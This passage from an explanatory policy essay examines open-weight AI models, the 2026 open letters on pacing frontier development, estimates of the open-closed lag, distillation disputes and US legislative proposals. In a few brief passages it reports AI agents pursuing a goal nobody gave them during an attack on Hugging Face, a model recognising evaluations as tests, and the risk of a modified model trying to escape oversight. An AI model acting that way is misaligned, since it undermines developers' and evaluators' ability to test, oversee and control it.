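| Research commons, as proposed | Build and study models with shared computing power | Not yet settled |
| Vetted hosted access | Use the model and test its answers | The developer, which can change its mind |
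| Vetted access to a model's internals | Inspect and tamper with the model on the lab's servers | The developer, unless a law gives others a say |
| Tiered release | More at each stage | The developer, using its own or shared criteria |

Developers make most of these decisions, including whether to open a model, so Konwinski's objection to Anthropic also applies to open release. A company that publishes weights makes an irreversible choice on behalf of everyone the model might affect. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and check each release against them. This limits Zuckerberg's personal discretion, but he controls the company, and the public has no vote.

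A research commons would not automatically be more democratic. The Laude Institute already runs a programme called Moonshots, which has $17.25 million of US public money as well as private funding. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, explains that a committee picks eight teams, which receive $250,000 each and have six months to compete for $10 million. He likens this to a start-up accelerator and thinks the topics favour industry. The programme may still fund good research, but a small group chooses what the public money supports.

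As Seger and colleagues argued, letting many people use AI is different from giving them influence over decisions about it. A legislature could give the public more of that influence by having an independent body decide which researchers may examine closed models. Labs could object on security grounds but could not exclude researchers for being critical. The body could hear appeals and publish its reasons. It could also decide that a model was too dangerous to open, even if many people wanted to download it.

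## Can the frontier be slowed while open models keep improving?

The leading labs could slow down while open models kept improving, but only until the open models caught up. Based on current estimates of the gap, that could take less than a year. The question became practical in the last week of July 2026, when a group of companies asked the US government to protect open models and more than a thousand AI employees asked it to prepare for slowing the frontier. OpenAI backed both requests.

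### Two open letters in one week

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter on Nvidia's website, came out on 24 July. Its first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies had signed by 2 August.

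The letter's signatories want the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They admit that a developer loses control of its weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz describes the letter as a response to a possible White House ban on Chinese open models, which had become better than American ones.

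*Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July. Individual employees signed this one. They worry about AI automating AI research and want the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier", including the technology and rules needed. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The total rose to 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies.

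The signatories were still a small minority at their companies. They made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count from the first evening reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Senior people were more likely to sign.

In July the signatories jointly asked only for governments to have the option of a slowdown later, although some, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, argued that survival depended on one. The limited request let people who disagreed about how soon a slowdown would be needed sign the same text. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns AI could wipe out humanity, thought it made the letter too soft. He suspected readers would take "emerging risks" to mean the recent hacking incidents, while many signatories meant human extinction.

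### Do the letters contradict each other?

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* presents the letters as opposites but notes that many of the same firms were behind both. The contrast looks sharpest at Meta. On the day its chief scientist signed the pacing letter, Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

The texts themselves are compatible. The companies wrote about who should be able to download and modify models, while the employees wrote about how fast the most capable systems should improve and never mention open weights. The companies list faster innovation among the benefits of openness, but they don't say how fast the frontier should move. They advise organisations to save frontier-scale models for problems that need them and to use cheaper, specialised models for everything else, which organisations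 could still do if the frontier slowed. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, similarly points out that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could go on using hosted models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today.

The requests conflict when an open model reaches the frontier. A government that wanted to pace "frontier-wide progress", as the employees put it, would then have to slow an open developer too. The companies want to keep the frontier "plural" and oppose premature restrictions, but they don't say when a restriction would stop being premature. OpenAI could therefore support both letters without contradicting itself or saying what it would want done about an open model at the frontier.

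### What Anthropic wants for open models

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the open-weights letter. In a statement on 27 July, it called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese ones. Amodei, who wrote the statement, is most afraid that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. A ban wouldn't prevent this, because the government could use a secret model that no American company had used. He also fears that criminals will misuse open models, but a ban on legitimate businesses wouldn't stop criminals.

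He also proposed that the United States keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to some of it because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

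In an August reply to the investor Gavin Baker on X, Amodei wrote that pacing, at least in the form Anthropic prefers, would limit the very best models while "not constraining those who are catching up". It would therefore hurt the frontier labs' business and help their challengers, including developers of open models. He pointed out that California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

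This is Anthropic's interpretation, since the pacing letter doesn't specify whom a slowdown would bind. The challengers that Anthropic would leave entirely free are mainly American and European, because Amodei's proposals on chips and distillation are meant to hold back Chinese developers, which make most of the leading open models. In August, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

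The larger difficulty is that open models would be catching up only temporarily, for a period that depends on how far behind they are.

### Measuring the open-closed lag

The *open-closed lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026. Epoch combines each model's results on many tests into a single score. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which that model might have equalled the best model in the world.

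"Might have equalled" is a generous standard. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its data and recalculated the scores. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of those samples. When it required the open model's main score to be higher, the estimated lag grew to six months.

Open models could be even more than six months behind the frontier. They tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to tests they can see. Leading labs also keep some of their best models unreleased, so Epoch AI can't score them.

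METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Mozilla's simplified analysis of METR's data put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. It also found that the length of task open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months without anyone slowing down. But these trends cover a short period, and Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

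The lag also varies by skill. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking in July and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and set them to attack simulated networks. One network attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the simulated networks, though AISI had fewer networks and considers them weaker evidence. For open models from the first nine months of 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

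AISI warned that open models might not quickly match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In October, a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, by then GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. The two organisations use different tests, so this figure doesn't show that the lag had grown since July, but it is a reason to doubt that the lag was shrinking steadily.

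### What happens if only the leaders slow down

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose open models are four months behind the leading labs, and the labs then halve their speed while open developers continue at the same pace. The table shows progress in months of work at the old pace, starting from where the leading labs were when the slowdown began.

| Months since the slowdown began | Leaders' position | Open models' position | Remaining gap | Age of the closed model that open models match |
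|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 4 months |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 months |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 months |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | New |

The gap closes after eight months. From then on, open releases are at the frontier, so a developer can no longer widen access safely by opening only what is behind it. The last column matters to defenders, who use the lag to prepare for anyone being able to download today's best hacking abilities. In this example, their head start disappears between the fourth month and the eighth.

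More generally, if the leaders start g months ahead and slow to a fraction s of their old speed, the gap closes after

g/(1 − s) months

By that point the frontier is g months behind its old schedule, whatever s is. In the example, the leaders have made four months of progress in eight months, so the slowdown has delayed the frontier by four months. If they had stopped completely, the open models would have caught up after four months and the delay would have been the same. The leaders can choose how quickly to use up their lead, but they can't delay the frontier by more than that lead unless the followers slow down too.

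Amodei hopes for much more time than a four- or six-month lag provides. In his September essay, he wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety work.

The followers probably would slow down, however, because part of their progress comes from the leaders. They distil the leaders' models, copy published methods and learn from each new release what is possible. Suppose a fraction c of the followers' progress depends on the leaders in this way and slows in proportion. The time gained by the moment they catch up is then

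g/(1 − c) months

If half of the followers' progress depends on the leaders, and the leaders slow to half speed, a four-month lead takes 16 months to close and the slowdown delays the frontier by eight months. For the delay to reach a full year, two-thirds of the followers' progress would have to depend on the leaders. Nobody knows the true share. It probably changes as the followers catch up, since a developer that has caught up must find the next improvement itself.

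Two other assumptions could be wrong in the leaders' favour. The leaders may have unreleased models that put them further ahead than public tests show. Followers may also run short of computing power as training runs get larger, which is why Amodei emphasises chip controls so strongly. But if Mozilla's trends are right, open developers are improving faster than closed ones, and the leaders would lose their advantage in task length in about five months if they slowed to half speed.

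### Kimi K3 and the dispute over distillation

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to the investor Tunguz, and promised to publish its weights at the end of the month. The model gave the White House a new reason to worry that American open models were falling behind.

K3 came close to the best closed models in some kinds of work. Mozilla reports that it ranked first in blind comparisons of website code and scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. It was further behind Fable 5 at fixing real software problems, scoring 81.2 to 86.6, and clearly behind in professional knowledge work. Developers ran most of these tests themselves. Willison notes that K3 had also designed a chip to run a tiny model built like itself. A month earlier, Anthropic had limited Fable's help with some kinds of frontier work, including AI chip design.

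People disagree about how Chinese developers got so close. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of running "industrial-scale distillation campaigns", in which they train cheaper models on Claude's answers. Amodei says this takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets China build better models than its supply of chips would normally allow. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them.

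Critics answer that distillation is an ordinary part of AI development. Axios reports that they also think Anthropic lacks credibility on the issue because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books. The companies behind the open-weights letter defend distillation as a widely used technique and ask governments not to confuse it with theft.

The two sides are closer on policy than this suggests. The companies accept that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern, and they want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address it. Amodei endorsed that approach. The two sides still have to agree on where legitimate distillation ends. A start-up that trains a small customer-service model on a few thousand of Claude's answers uses the same technique as a lab that collects millions through fake accounts.

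If Amodei is right about what distillation can do, distillation threatens the leaders' profits more than it threatens a slowdown. A developer that relies on copying the best closed model will slow down when that model stops improving. Developers that can make progress without the leaders are the most likely to break a slowdown. Preventing distillation would still help, because developers that rely on it would be further behind when a slowdown began.

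When a lab sells hosted access to a frontier model, it can also shorten the lag between closed and open models, because competitors can train their own models on its answers (distillation). The lab can reduce distillation by delaying general release, but then its paying customers also have to wait.

### What Amodei's two essays propose

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei considered the steps urgent because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of AI agents could pursue a goal nobody had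 given them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet.

If so, open models could reach the same level a few months later. But Xataka's *Frenar la IA suena a proteger a la humanidad* points out that the September essay never uses the words "open weights". So the essay doesn't explain how a slowdown would deal with developers who catch up and then give their models away.

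The November essay turns the plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier. None is specifically about open weights. Testing would most naturally apply to open models, since Amodei had said in July that it should cover them.

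Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* describes several limits that Anthropic announced on itself alongside the November essay. The company delayed the start of initial training for its next model from November to January to improve its security and its work on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. It also held back general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, from every frontier lab.

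The blog's main complaint is that outsiders can't check the delay because they never saw Anthropic's original schedule. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. In October, before it sold shares to the public, the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month to investors and listed the effect of such measures on its competitive position as a risk. A false statement to investors could bring legal penalties, so it is unlikely that the company invented the delay for publicity. But it kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

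Outside evaluators could make such promises easier to check. Anthropic says it has begun working with them, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Even if Anthropic keeps every promise, the effect on the frontier will be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect can be that much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, and its rivals keep working. As in the earlier calculation, a lab that slows down alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead over the next lab, plus any time the next lab loses because it has less to learn from the first.

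A legal wait that applied to every frontier lab would slow the frontier more. A single 90-day wait would be shorter than a four-month lag between frontier and open models. If each new generation of models required another wait, the second would use up the rest of the lag, assuming that the leaders made no progress during the waits and the open developers never slowed. In practice, the leaders would keep working with their older models, so the waits would delay them less and they would lose less of their lead.

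### "They could just stop"

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the pacing letter by noting that the people asking for a slowdown ran the companies. "They could just stop," he wrote. The usual reply, which appears in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), is that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, two sides would both be better off cooperating, but each does better for itself by refusing, whatever the other does. Two labs might both prefer a slower race, but if one slows alone, it loses customers, investors and researchers to the other, and the frontier advances anyway.

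The reply explains why labs do not stop for long, but it does not justify everything they do. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers later told the company they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half of the tests as tests. OpenAI released it anyway. The company didn't need a new international agreement to hold Astra back until it had better tests, though doing so would have hurt its business.

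Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His own company illustrates the problem with relying on restraint. METR estimated that Anthropic was recently improving its models about twice as fast as before, so halving that speed would only return it to roughly its earlier pace.

### Why would China wait?

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Neither government has shown much interest in slowing down. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay on the blog The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to shut China out of the rules for AI.

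Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Because the best open models are mostly Chinese, their lag behind closed models roughly measures that lead. A lead of four to seven months allows some precautions, such as a few weeks of extra testing before each release, but not the year or two he would like.

Chip controls could extend it, but the US government was partly relaxing them. In July it allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers with a 25% surcharge but still blocked the newer Blackwell chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. An American official called the quantity shipped trivial. Nvidia, a leading supporter of the open-weights letter, profits from selling chips and from wide use of open models that run on them.

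Mowshowitz thinks Amodei underestimates the American lead. He also doubts that Chinese labs would advance the frontier much if they reached it, which would make a slowdown last longer than the simple calculation suggests. DeepSeek's earlier success in reasoning is some evidence against him, but matching a leader in one area is easier than leading in all of them.

An agreement with China would remove the problem instead of postponing it. Dean Ball, who had attacked Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable and later joined OpenAI, signed the pacing letter and argued that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. The two governments have so far taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far short of a limit on how fast AI advances. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argue in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*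 for preparing anyway, with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Developing ways to verify an agreement would be one such measure, and nobody could do it quickly in a crisis.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

Critics of letters like this one often suspect that leading companies want rules to keep smaller rivals out. Xataka also points to a commercial motive, because open models are driving down the price of AI. It reports that GPT-5.5 cost 150 times as much as DeepSeek's V4 Flash for the same amount of output, and that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33% in 2025.

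Pacing in the form Amodei described would make that problem worse for the leading labs, because they would improve more slowly while cheap competitors caught up. It is therefore hard to see pacing as a plan to protect their profits. But as competitors closed the gap, the leaders would have more and more reason to ask for wider rules. A lab that had accepted a slowdown for safety reasons would have both a safety and a financial argument for extending the slowdown to an open developer one month behind. Outsiders would again have trouble telling which reason mattered more.

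Who sets the limits therefore matters as much as who is bound by them first. Amodei wants American labs to be able to coordinate on safety, which would require government support because competition law restricts such agreements. Xataka objects that Mistral, which sells open models, would be affected by these agreements without taking part in them. Governments could address this objection by setting the limits themselves and giving smaller developers a say. Gold's proposal to require open weights for every public model would remove this advantage of the leading labs, but it would also remove the lag between frontier and open models.

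### Can anyone certify an open model?

Under the September plan, a model that reached a certain capability level would need a certificate that it had particular alignment properties. Xataka argues that closed labs, which control every copy of their models, could meet this requirement but open developers could not. Users can modify published weights, so a certificate would describe only the original version.

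For some properties, no test before release can guarantee how every later version of a model will behave. An evaluator might establish that a model does not try to escape human oversight, and a user could then train it to try.

Other properties can survive modification better. For example, a model may lack dangerous knowledge because the developer filtered it out of the training data or kept it in an unpublished module. Testers acting as attackers could retrain the model and measure how much of that knowledge they restored. An open model could pass such a test if it stayed within the limits even after the attack.

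A model that failed might still be safe enough for hosted access. The rule would then treat open and closed models differently, but only because they carry different risks. Mowshowitz points out that a law can't both allow anyone to publish any open model and prevent catastrophic misuse of open models. The effect on open developers depends on where the threshold is set. If it is a fixed level of capability, every good open model will eventually reach it. If it moves with the frontier, open developers will stay exempt for longer, but the models they can release without a certificate will become steadily more dangerous.

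### How US proposals treat open weights

According to Mozilla, US policymakers debated banning Chinese open models over the summer and decided against it. Most other proposals from that period would mainly burden companies that host large closed models.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in an emergency, with fines of up to about $20 million a day. It applies only to hosted models and exempts open weights because, as Mowshowitz observes, an open model cannot have a kill switch.

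The FRONTIER Act, from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. In the version they introduced in July, the full licensing system applied only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. According to an early analysis that Mowshowitz cites, the bill would not end open-source AI, but a problem with it is that a regulator could later change the thresholds. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Congress had not passed it by early December.

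The White House's voluntary testing framework reviewed certain closed frontier models for hacking risks, but as of August it did not cover open ones, The Next Web reported. Amodei believed the administration also meant to test open models as they approached the frontier. That would fit the evidence on how far open models trail closed ones better than a permanent exemption, since testing would begin before open models reached the frontier.

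Exempting open models from a slowdown does little to weaken it while they are well behind the best closed models. If they catch up, the exemption would cover the most capable models in the world, and the slowdown would restrict only developers of closed models, who can still withdraw them. A developer could also avoid the rules for hosted models by publishing a model's weights and letting other companies run it.

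Lawmakers could avoid this by basing the limit on what a developer is training, whatever it plans to do with the finished model. An open developer could then catch up to the frontier, but would have to slow down once it got there, as its closed competitors had. Whether it could publish the weights of a frontier model would remain a separate decision, based on tests of what people could do with a modified copy. The United States could impose such a limit on Meta or Thinking Machines, but would need China's cooperation to impose one on Moonshot or Z.ai.
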